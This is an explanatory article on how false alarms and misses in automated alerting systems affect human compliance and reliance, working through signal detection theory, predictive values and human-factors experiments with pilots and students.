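# False Alarms and Misses in Automated Alerting: How Each Changes Trust and Behaviour

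## The two errors of an alerting system

An alerting system monitors something for a particular event and gives a signal when the evidence for that event is strong enough. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in aircraft cockpits, medical screening tests and software that flags posts for a human moderator. All of them make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alert when the event is absent, and a miss is when the event is present but there is no alert. People in medicine and machine learning call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", respectively.

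Both errors can do direct harm, such as a needless evacuation or an untreated tumour. Operators also learn from these errors and change how they use the system. After a long run of false alarms, they may take longer to respond to the next alert. If they discover an event that the system missed, they may start checking the raw data even when no alert sounds. Psychologists and engineers have run experiments on these reactions for several decades. Understanding the results requires a little vocabulary and some arithmetic, most of it from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists then adopted.

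### Four outcomes, and why errors happen

The simplest alerting system has two outputs, an alert or silence, and the event is either present or absent. That makes four possible outcomes:

- a **hit**: the system alerts and the event is present
- a **miss**: the system is silent and the event is present
- a **false alarm**: the system alerts and the event is absent
- a **correct rejection**: the system is silent and the event is absent.

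Errors happen because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure inside the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes give pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Anyone who sorts patients by pressure alone has to pick a cut-off, and any cut-off between 10 and 40 misclassifies some patients.

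Signal detection theory describes a detector by two separate properties. One is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well the detector separates events from non-events. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the standard version of the theory, in which the evidence from non-events follows one bell curve and the evidence from events follows another of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. At a d′ of 3, they overlap only in their tails, and a randomly chosen event will show stronger evidence than a randomly chosen non-event about 98 times in 100.

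The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system alerts. Moving it leaves the curves where they are, so it reduces one error only by increasing the other and doesn't make the detector better at telling events from non-events. In a hypothetical example from Swets and his co-authors, doctors screening for breast cancer follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is above 5%. They find 80 of every 100 cancers but wrongly pick out 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might find 95 of every 100 cancers, but they would also pick out 50 of every 100 women without cancer. The sensitivity is nearly the same at both thresholds, with a d′ of about 1.7.

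Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, which is often unavailable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) discusses a display that warns pilots well in advance of conflicts with other aircraft. The earlier the warning has to come, the less certain the future paths of the two planes are, and the lower the system's sensitivity. A pilot who wants more time to react therefore has to accept more false alarms or more misses.

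### Base rates and predictive values

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present. Together with the detector's sensitivity and threshold, it determines how likely an alert or a silence is to be correct. The table shows how a good detector, with a d′ of 3, performs at two thresholds on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real events (a base rate of 1%).

| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
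|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 868 | about 153 |
| Correct rejections | about 9,032 | about 9,747 |
| Share of alerts that are correct (PPV) | about 10% | about 34% |
| Share of silences that are correct (NPV) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Share of all cases classified correctly | 91.3% | 98.3% |

PPV stands for positive predictive value and NPV for negative predictive value. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define them as follows:

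PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

At the low threshold the PPV is 95 ÷ (95 + 868), or just under 10%. Nine in ten alerts are false, even though the detector finds 95% of events and raises no alert for 91% of non-events, because non-events outnumber events by 99 to 1. An 8.8% false alarm rate across 9,900 non-events produces 868 false alarms, while detecting 95% of 100 events produces only 95 hits.

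The role of the base rate is easier to see with the formula written in rates. Let *H* be the hit rate (hits as a share of all events), *F* the false-alarm rate (false alarms as a share of all non-events) and *p* the base rate. Then

PPV = *Hp* ÷ [*Hp* + *F*(1 − *p*)]

NPV = (1 − *F*)(1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − *F*)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *H*)*p*]

If half of the 10,000 cases are events, and the detector and its low threshold stay the same, there are 4,750 hits and about 440 false alarms, so the PPV is above 90%. The NPV drops to about 95%, because 250 of the silences are now misses. Manzey and colleagues used this dependence to design their experiments. They varied how often the critical event occurred, and as the PPV rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

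Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more events. For half of all alerts to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the hit rate has to be 99 times the false-alarm rate. With a d′ of 3, the threshold that gives this ratio causes the system to miss about 29 of the 100 events.

Many of the events that people most want to detect are far rarer than one in a hundred. Swets and colleagues cite a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered. It had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and was estimated to produce 5 million false alarms for every bomb found in ordinary operation, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. Collision warnings in cars have a milder version of the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*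 that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are so uncommon.

An alert with a low PPV can still be useful, though. In the 10,000 cases, the chance that any one case is an event is 1% before the system gives its output. At the low threshold, that chance rises to about 10% after an alert and falls to about 0.06% without one. Even though about nine in ten of these alerts are false, they may well be worth checking where checking takes little effort.

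### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy, the percentage of cases a system gets right, is close to useless for rare events, though people often describe systems by it alone. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) gives the example of a disease that 5% of patients have. A physician who calls every patient healthy will be right 95% of the time. In the 10,000 cases above, a system that never raised an alert would be right 99% of the time, more often than the working detector at either threshold, even though it would miss every real event.

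The percentage of cases a system gets right also depends on how common the condition is, even if the system stays the same. Metz describes a test that is right for 87% of patients in a group where about one in six has the disease. If 60% had it, the same test would be right for only 78% of the group, because it does worse on sick patients than on healthy ones.

Even for a fixed group of patients, accuracy does not distinguish misses from false alarms. Metz compares two imaginary tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. Test A misses 60 of the sick patients and raises 100 false alarms. Test B misses 120 and raises 40. Both tests make 160 errors, so both are 87% accurate. But Test A is worse if a false positive leads to dangerous surgery, and Test B is worse if a false negative leaves a curable disease to grow.

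Two alerting systems can be equally reliable overall but differ in how often they miss events and raise false alarms. In both of Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the basic on/off version of their cockpit warning was right in 60 of 80 cases. Its 20 errors were 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. Both systems were 75% reliable, so a pilot couldn't tell from that figure which one was in the cockpit.

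### What the operator experiences

Engineers usually specify a detector by its hit rate, which is how often it alerts when there is an event, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it alerts when there isn't. This suits their purposes because neither rate depends on the base rate, so a figure from one set of cases still applies where events are more or less common. An operator, however, has to judge from the presence or absence of an alert whether there is probably an event.

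Manzey and colleagues therefore assume that operators learn the PPV and NPV roughly from experience, but not the hit and false-alarm rates behind them. It is hard to see how this assumption could be wrong. An operator can get a rough idea of the PPV by remembering how the last few dozen alerts turned out. To work out the false-alarm rate, the operator would also have to count all the uneventful cases in which the system rightly stayed silent, which nobody does.

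The two ways of counting can give very different impressions of the same machine. At the low threshold in the example, an engineer can truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 9% even though the operator finds that 90% of the alerts are false. Swets and colleagues warn that confusion between these two probabilities is widespread. The phrase "false-alarm rate" adds to the confusion because it is easily misread as the share of alerts that are false.

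Raising the threshold also changes how reliable alerts seem to the operator much more than how reliable silences seem. Going from the low threshold to the higher one raises the PPV from about 10% to about 34%, which anybody who answers the alerts would notice. It also quadruples the misses, from 5 to 20, but the NPV hardly changes, because when events are rare, nearly every silence is correct wherever the threshold is set. There is one miss in about 1,800 silences at the low threshold and one in about 490 at the higher one.

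### Why designers choose low thresholds

Designers usually set the threshold low because, according to Wickens and Colcombe, they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. This is a form of fail-safe engineering, in which a system that is bound to fail sometimes is designed to fail in the less harmful way. A needless warning distracts a pilot for a few seconds, but failing to warn of high ground may lead to a crash.

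In the example, the low threshold catches 15 more events than the higher one and produces about 715 more false alarms, or roughly 48 for each extra event. By this simple calculation, the low threshold is better if a miss does more than about 48 times as much harm as a false alarm. Few people would hesitate to choose it for detecting fires or preventing mid-air collisions.

Purchasing practice has pushed in the same direction. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high hit rate and did not mention false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. As the arithmetic would predict, the result was many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe cite conflict-detection systems in air traffic control in which well over half of the alarms may be false. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials had begun to ask whether one true alarm in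 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

False alarms can also be disruptive. A single aircraft that circles the field because of a wind-shear alarm can put extra strain on the controllers of a busy airport for several hours. False alarms can even lead to misses, because a device that is shut down for distracting people no longer detects anything. Swets and colleagues also recount that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on commercial airliners because they seriously distracted pilots and controllers.

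Another problem with the figure of 48 to 1 is that it assumes the operator will answer the nine-hundredth alert as promptly as the first, and will be no warier of silence from a system that misses 20 events than from one that misses 5. If false alarms make people slow to comply with alerts, some of the 15 extra hits will do no good. If misses make people unwilling to rely on silence, the quieter system will take up time and attention that its low number of alerts was supposed to save. Choosing a threshold therefore depends on how each error affects the operator, which can't be calculated from the counts alone.

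## Compliance and reliance: two ways of depending on an alert

A plant operator has a warning light for an overheating pump and a gauge that shows the pump's temperature. The operator can depend on the light in two ways. When the light comes on, they can shut the pump down immediately. While it stays off, they can ignore the gauge and do other work. An operator may do one without the other. For example, someone who shuts the pump down at every warning might still check the gauge every few minutes in case the light has failed to come on.

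Researchers call it "compliance" when an alert sounds and people act as it indicates, and "reliance" when people neither act nor check while the system is silent.

### Where the distinction came from

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction between compliance and reliance after an experiment in which students ran a simulated production process (*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, 2001). The students judged a visual stimulus and decided whether to produce, with help from a two-state warning indicator. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to the stimulus. In some conditions the warnings had no correlation with the state of the system.

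Students with a worthless indicator kept responding to it until the end of the experiment, even though overall performance improved with practice. They found it particularly hard to ignore when Meyer integrated it with the stimulus they were judging. Students with valid warnings didn't make the best use of them either.

Maltz and Meyer, in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, ran a similar experiment in which a temperature appeared briefly on a screen and participants decided whether to continue or halt production. Participants earned rewards for producing when the system was intact and were heavily penalised for producing at dangerous temperatures. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, report that across both experiments people gave more weight to better warnings, but generally less than was warranted.

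In 2001, Meyer wrote only of a "possible distinction" between two dimensions of users' trust. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) made the distinction part of a general analysis of warnings and described compliance and reliance as two forms of response. He sorted the influences on them into normative factors (roughly, what a rational person would weigh), features of the task and characteristics of the operator.

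### Reliance in the broad sense, trust and complacency

Many authors use "reliance" for any use of automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe people who fail to rely on automation appropriately, and they treat trust as guiding reliance. In this broad sense, reliance includes compliance, so a pilot who obeys every alert is also relying on the system.

Boubin and Rusnock (2017), in *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams*, applied both terms to automation that acts by itself. They defined compliance as accepting what the automation does and reliance as accepting what it doesn't do. Their 36 participants played a game similar to air traffic control, in which software drew a route for any ship that the player had not routed within two seconds. The compliance rate was the share of the software's routes that players left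 unchanged, and the reliance rate was the share of ships for which they let the software draw the first route. When the software imitated the player's own way of drawing, the compliance rate was 79% and the reliance rate was 70%.

Letting software go first is delegation, though. The game has no detector whose silence could be right or wrong, so we can't use the 70% figure to predict how people act when an alarm stays silent.

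Trust is an attitude, whereas compliance and reliance are behaviours. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, prefer the behavioural terms because researchers can observe behaviour directly, without assuming a psychological cause. They cite people who reported high trust in automation but chose to work manually, and people who had little trust in it but used it anyway, particularly when they were busy. Some researchers have proposed an attitude to match each behaviour. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, discuss "trust in signals" and "trust in nonsignals". Testing that idea requires trust ratings as well as measures of behaviour.

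Unlike "reliance", "complacency" is a criticism. Drnec and colleagues describe it as monitoring that is less than optimal and harms performance. An operator who rarely looks at the gauge because the light has never failed in ten years may be making good use of their time. They are complacent only if the likelihood and consequences of a miss justified more checking. The same test should apply to over-compliance, which Drnec and colleagues define as accepting all of the automation's suggestions without confirming them. If nearly every alert is correct and checking takes time, accepting them all may be the best policy.

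### How researchers measure the two responses

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of alerts that people act on or of silences in which they do nothing. It is easy to collect, but people can agree with a system without depending on it.

An experiment by Douer and Meyer can illustrate the problem. Students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, and a red or green square showed how a classification system had judged it. Two in five items were defective. In one condition, the students could tell defective items from intact ones as well as the system could. With the best cutoff, either one working alone would catch about 87% of defective items and wrongly reject about 13% of intact ones. A student in this condition who never looked at the square, and whose errors were unrelated to the system's, would still reject about 74% of the items marked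 red and accept about 80% of those marked green. High agreement with the system therefore doesn't show that a student used it.

Agreement rates also don't show whether operators check alerts before acting on them. If half of all alerts are correct, an operator who checks each one and acts only on the true ones will act on 50% of them. An operator who acts on every second alert without checking will have the same rate, but will fail to act on about half of the true alerts.

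Response times show hesitation, which may be the only sign of falling compliance when people eventually answer every alert. But an operator may answer slowly because they were checking the alert, or because they were busy with something else when it sounded. Responses to silence are even harder to time because silence has no starting point. Experimenters can get round this by showing a green light whenever the system finds nothing and asking participants to respond to it. However, the light makes the absence of an alert much more noticeable than it would be in a control room, where there would be no signal.

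A more exact measure comes from signal detection theory. An operator who can see the raw data has a cutoff too, namely the strength of evidence at which they conclude that the event is present. Someone who takes the system into account will accept weaker evidence after an alert and demand stronger evidence during silence. Douer and Meyer measured the distance between these two cutoffs, in standard deviations of the evidence:

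| Student's own d′ | System's d′ | Best distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The students who had poor information of their own and a good system had the most to gain from the coloured square, but they moved their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have.

To separate compliance from reliance, a researcher needs the cutoff a person uses with no system, as well as the same person's cutoffs when the system does and doesn't give an alert. The distance between the last two gives only the combined shift. Meyer and Kuchar give an example on a scale where evidence from non-events centres on −0.5 and evidence from events on 0.5. The best unaided cutoff is −0.69. It falls to −1.32 after an alert and rises to 0.31 when the system gives no alert. The best response is therefore a shift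 of 0.63 for compliance and about 1.01 for reliance.

This method needs many trials on which the researcher knows the right answer. If participants are still learning the task during the baseline measurement, the effects of practice can look like effects of the system. The method also assumes that people read the evidence equally well with and without an alert. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment suggesting that they don't, perhaps because people look more carefully once an alert has sounded.

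Experimenters often measure reliance through a second task. People who rely on the system's silence can give more attention to the second task, so they should do better on it while the system is quiet. Only performance during quiet periods should be scored, because false alarms interrupt the second task whether or not they have changed how people treat silence, and an overall score would count those interruptions as lost reliance. A high score can also mean that the person has lost interest in the monitoring task.

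Eye-tracking is more direct. A pilot who keeps looking at the raw traffic data when no alert has sounded is not relying on the system very much. But people can look at a gauge out of habit without taking in what it shows, and they can notice some things at the edge of vision without looking directly at them.

Researchers can also record each time a participant looks up the underlying data. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, measured how often people re-checked after alarms and after non-alarms. In some of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants could check the raw data, but doing so took time away from another task. The number of checks then depends on the effort each one takes as well as on the alert system, and most people would probably check more often if the data were in plain view.

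### What a rational operator would do

These measures show what people do, and judging whether it is sensible requires a standard. Suppose an alert sounds and the operator cannot check it. They know only the PPV and the costs. Let *F* now stand for the cost of a needless response (in the earlier formulas it was the false-alarm rate), and let *M* be the loss from ignoring a true alert. A response is needless with probability 1 − PPV, and ignoring the alert causes a loss with probability PPV. The operator should respond if

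PPV × *M* > (1 − PPV) × *F*

which rearranges to

PPV > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a true alert is as bad as responding to a false one, the operator should respond when more than half of the alerts are correct. If ignoring a true alert is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

At the low threshold, the detector in the 10,000-case example produces about nine false alarms for every hit, so by this rule answering every alert is worthwhile if *M* is more than about nine times *F*. At the higher threshold it produces about two false alarms per hit, so *M* only has to be more than about twice *F*.

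When the PPV and costs are fixed, the best policy is to answer every alert or none. Manzey and colleagues call this extreme responding and note that many people do something else, such as answering roughly the share of alerts they believe to be correct.

The operator can also check whether an alert is true. If a check costs *C* and always reveals the truth in time, it is the best choice when *C* is less than both (1 − PPV) × *F* and PPV × *M*. A check is worth most when the PPV equals *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), because responding and ignoring are then equally good. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alert is most uncertain, but on this calculation a check is worth most there only if *F* and *M* are equal. When *M* is 20 times *F*, a check is worth most at a PPV of about 5% and only about half as much at 50%.

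During silence the chance that the system has missed an event is 1 − NPV. If *M* is also the loss from leaving a missed event alone, checking a silent case is worthwhile only if

(1 − NPV) × *M* > *C*

At the higher threshold in the 10,000-case example, about one silence in 490 is a miss, so checking every silent case is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than making about 490 checks. At the low threshold, the figure is about 1,800. An operator who never looks at the raw data may therefore be acting sensibly, even if the system misses a fifth of all events.

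Operators often have some evidence of their own, such as an odd noise from the pump. Signal detection theory measures the strength of this evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is when the event is present than when it is absent. In the notation used here, Meyer and Kuchar's formulas imply that the operator should act if the likelihood ratio is higher than

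(*F* ÷ *M*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV after an alert, or

(*F* ÷ *M*) × NPV ÷ (1 − NPV) during silence.

In the low-threshold example, with *M* at 20 times *F*, an operator with no alerting system should act if the likelihood ratio of their own evidence is above about 5. After an alert, the ratio only has to be above about 0.46, so they should act even on evidence that is twice as probable without an event as with one. During silence, it has to be above about 90, so they would need very strong evidence to act. If the operator's own evidence points neither way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the formula for alerts gives the same answer as the simple PPV rule.

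All this assumes that the operator and the system draw on separate information. If the light and the gauge use the same faulty sensor, a normal gauge reading is weak evidence of whether the light is right.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much a person could gain by combining the two sources perfectly. An operator and a system that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the system has a d′ of 2, the operator can raise it only to about 2.06. An operator who then gives the system too little weight will do worse than the system alone.

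### Are compliance and reliance independent?

According to Manzey and colleagues, Meyer's 2004 analysis treats compliance and reliance as independent, with false alarms mainly affecting compliance and misses mainly affecting reliance. The argument for a strict version of this claim has three premises:

1. Once an alert sounds, the PPV is the only property of the system that matters.
2. While the system is silent, the NPV is the only property that matters.
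3. False alarms lower only the PPV, and misses lower only the NPV.

False alarms should therefore not change a rational operator's reliance, and misses should not change their compliance. To predict what real people do, we must also assume that they keep the two values separate in their minds.

The premise about alerts holds for a single alert that nobody can check. If 90% of alerts are correct, this one has a 90% chance of being correct, however many events the system misses. The premise is less secure when the operator has other sources of information. An operator who no longer relies on silence may already be watching the gauge when the alert comes on, and can dismiss a false alarm at once. Misses have then changed how the operator responds to alerts, even if the PPV is the same.

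The premise about silence has a similar weakness. An operator who has just checked the gauge because of a false alarm has less reason to check it again during the silence that follows.

Extra misses lower the PPV as well as the negative predictive value if the number of false alarms stays the same, so the premise that each error lowers only one predictive value is wrong. Each extra miss means one fewer hit, which makes false alarms a larger share of the alerts. Suppose a system detects 90 of 100 events and raises 10 false alarms, so that its PPV is 90%. If it detects only 50 of the events and still raises 10 false alarms, its PPV falls to 50 ÷ 60, or 83%.

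Misses can therefore lower compliance for a rational reason. An operator with their own evidence should require a likelihood ratio 1.8 times as high before acting on an alert from the worse system. If participants answer fewer alerts after the system starts missing events, that alone doesn't show that the misses have damaged their general trust in it.

The effect is fairly small, though. The 40 extra misses lower the PPV only as much as 8 extra false alarms would. If an operator has no other evidence and cannot check the alert, the fall from 90% to 83% changes the best decision only when a needless response is five to nine times as bad as ignoring a true alert, which is the case for few alarms.

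More misses also don't always mean a lower PPV. When a designer raises a detector's threshold, false alarms fall faster than hits, which is why the PPV was better at the higher threshold in the 10,000-case example, despite the extra misses. The PPV falls when misses increase but false alarms stay the same, either because the detector's sensitivity gets worse or because an experimenter programs in more misses.

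False alarms can lower the NPV in the same way, because each one means one fewer correct rejection. But when events are rare, correct rejections are so numerous that the effect is small. With 20 misses in the 10,000 cases, an increase from 153 to 868 false alarms lowers the NPV only from 99.80% to 99.78%. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, a result that the NPV can't explain if events are rare.

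A clean test of independence has to vary one predictive value while holding the other constant, so changing the number of one kind of error is not enough. In the example with 100 events, an experimenter who cut the hits from 90 to 50 would also have to cut the false alarms from 10 to about 6 to keep the PPV near 90%.

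## Experiments comparing alarm-prone and miss-prone automation

If false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance, people should respond differently to systems that make different kinds of error. Researchers have tested this by giving one group an alarm-prone system, whose errors are mostly false alarms, and another a miss-prone system, whose errors are mostly misses. Many of these experiments measure reliance with a second task.

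Experiments have partly supported the prediction. Misses usually reduce reliance and leave compliance alone, but false alarms often reduce both. Some researchers have concluded that false alarms are the more harmful error, though the evidence for that is weaker.

### Simulated drone flights

Several of the early comparisons came from the University of Illinois, where pilots flew simulated drones. In a 2006 study by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, the pilots steered a drone through waypoints, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An alert sounded when the automation detected a failure. The gauges had green and red zones, so checking an alert took very little effort.

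Two papers describe this study's findings differently. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), written while the study was still in press, reports that the two kinds of error had separate effects. More misses made pilots worse at their other tasks, and more false alarms made them worse at responding to failures. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports that misses affected only reliance, but that false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. It adds that the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to settle the question.

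Wickens and colleagues repeated part of the study with an eye-tracker. Their 39 student pilots encountered ten system failures over nine mission legs. One group had no alerts and another had a perfect system. The alarm-prone system gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone system missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The looking times in the table come from quiet periods of the flight, and the other two rows come from busy periods.

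| | No alerts | Perfect | Alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time on the ground image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone system spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots who had no alerts, but when an alert sounded, they looked as quickly as pilots with the perfect system. Pilots with the alarm-prone system took 16 seconds to look after an alert, nearly as long as unaided pilots took to notice a failure. Wickens and colleagues estimate that pilots with the alarm-prone system then spent another 7.5 seconds examining the gauges before they responded.

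With these delays, pilots using the alarm-prone system detected only 42% of failures in busy periods, compared with 92% for unaided pilots. In quiet periods every group detected every failure, so false alarms seriously harmed detection only when pilots had other urgent work.

The alarm-prone system also seems to have reduced reliance somewhat. Pilots who used it looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect system, and about as much as unaided pilots. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms made these pilots distrust the system in general. But the system had also missed one failure in ten, which gave pilots another reason to check the gauges when it was silent. They still looked at the ground image nearly as much as pilots with the perfect system, so the extra checking took little attention from the search for targets.

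The two imperfect systems differed by only two false alarms and two misses. The researchers had also told the pilots in advance which kind of error to expect. Some of the difference in behaviour may therefore come from the instructions rather than from what the pilots learnt by using the system.

### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley wanted a test with many more errors and a more sensitive second task. They divided 32 undergraduates into four groups. The students used a joystick to control a drifting target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To detect a failure, they had to work out the gauge's value from a needle and a bar, then decide whether it was outside a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

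Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half of the trials contained a failure. At the end of each trial, the screen flashed green for a correct response or red for an incorrect one. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid, which spoke the word "one" whenever there was a failure. The other two groups had aids that were mirror images of each other:

| | Alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
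|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | 100% | 56% |

As in the eye-tracking study, the researchers told students whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error it would make.

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert from the alarm-prone aid, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect aid. Students with no aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The alarm-prone aid also made students less accurate than those with no aid, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03.

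Misses did not slow the response to alerts. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about the same as students with the perfect aid. A rational operator would do the same, because every alert from the miss-prone aid was correct. But the result doesn't rule out some loss of compliance, because students who were already watching the gauge could confirm an alert almost instantly. The figure also comes from only seven students, with eight alerts each, after the researchers excluded one member of the group for unusually poor tracking.

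Students accepted 35% of the false alarms but went along with only 5% of the misses. They also accepted 93% of the alarm-prone aid's true alerts, so they must often have been reading the gauge to tell true alerts from false ones. The difference in acceptance therefore doesn't show that they had more confidence in the alarm-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues take the slow responses as further evidence that students were double-checking. They think students with the miss-prone aid caught nearly all of its errors because they monitored the gauge more thoroughly.

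The most surprising result was that students with the alarm-prone aid made significantly larger tracking errors than students with the perfect aid, even while the aid was silent. The researchers measured how far students let the drifting target stray from the start of each trial until a failure or false alarm. The alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have relied on its silence and ignored the gauge during this time. The difference was also significant on trials in which the aid stayed silent throughout.

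Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, but the students may have checked the gauge before the alert simply to prepare for it. The alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who expects to have to check a difficult gauge within seconds might reasonably look at it in advance, even if they fully believe that silence means there is no failure. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students responded slowly when the alert came, but the students might have been even slower if they hadn't looked beforehand.

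The experiment found that false alarms did more harm than misses to the task the aid was supposed to help with. It didn't show this for the second task. Average tracking error was 243 with the alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Changing one predictive value at a time

Each faulty aid in the tracking experiment had two outputs, one of which was always right. Few real systems are like that, and a perfect output may be unusually easy for people to learn. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) therefore tested systems that could be wrong both when they gave an alert and when they didn't.

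Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Each image contained nine digits and stayed on the screen for two seconds, and half of the images contained a 3. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the 3 was present or a green cue indicated that it was absent. For two groups, the cues had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of 75% or 95%. For the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was 75% or 95%.

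The students also completed blocks without cues, so the researchers could measure compliance and reliance separately, as shifts from each person's unaided cutoff.

Changing the PPV had a large effect on reliance, but changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance. When 95% of the red cues were correct, students demanded stronger evidence of a target after a green cue than without cues. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, green cues had no measurable effect on how much evidence students demanded, even though 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups.

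Response times suggest that students had not stopped using the green cues altogether. A green cue made correct responses about 0.4 seconds faster when the PPV was 75% and about 0.9 seconds faster when it was 95%.

This is better evidence than the tracking experiment that false alarms reduce reliance. Students saw a cue on every trial and learnt after each answer whether they had been right. They also had no second task that frequent alerts could interrupt, and they could not look ahead because the cue came before the image.

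However, the groups differed in more than their PPV. With the base rate at 50% and the NPV at 90%, raising the PPV from 75% to 95% requires a better detector, so the cue's d′ rose from 1.93 to 3.03 and overall accuracy rose from about 81% to about 92%. Overall accuracy alone can't easily explain why students relied more on the green cues, because the two groups with different NPVs had exactly the same difference in overall accuracy and their compliance didn't differ detectably.

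Each group had only 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of NPV on compliance. Students in every group also gave the cues too little weight. With the better cues, their d′ was 2.05 in the first cued block and 2.39 in the second, but they could have reached 3.03 by ignoring the images and following the cues.

### Checking under high and low risk

Reliance may be more fragile than compliance because people are particularly afraid of missing something important. Wiczorek and colleagues support this idea with an experiment by Gérard and Manzey. In that experiment, compliance fell by about a quarter when the PPV fell from 90% to 70%, while reliance fell by about as much when the NPV fell only from 98% to 93%.

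The two changes were similar in relative terms. As PPV fell, the share of alerts that were wrong tripled from 10% to 30%, and as NPV fell, the share of silences that were wrong rose 3.5-fold from 2% to 7%. If people respond to the relative change in how often each output is wrong, their two reactions were roughly in proportion to these increases.

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the role of fear more directly by changing how dangerous the task seemed. Their 72 students saw a blurred image for one second and could then give up two points to see it again for three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong answer lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

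Half of the students thought of the task as cancer screening with an alarm system. The others thought they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The alarm-prone system had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 80%. The miss-prone system had a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 60%, and a neutral system had 80% for both.

In the cancer version, students with the alarm-prone system often re-checked the image after either cue, while students with the miss-prone system re-checked mostly when the cue indicated no target. In the tissue version, students with the alarm-prone system re-checked much less after both cues. Changing the story made little difference to the other groups. This fits the idea that false alarms make people rely less on a system when they think a miss would be dangerous.

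The statistical evidence that false alarms and misses affect re-checking differently is weak. Showing this would require the effect of the system to depend on which cue the student had just seen, and the researchers found no significant interaction of this kind. The contrast between the alarm-prone and miss-prone systems therefore comes from comparing averages for groups of about 12 students.

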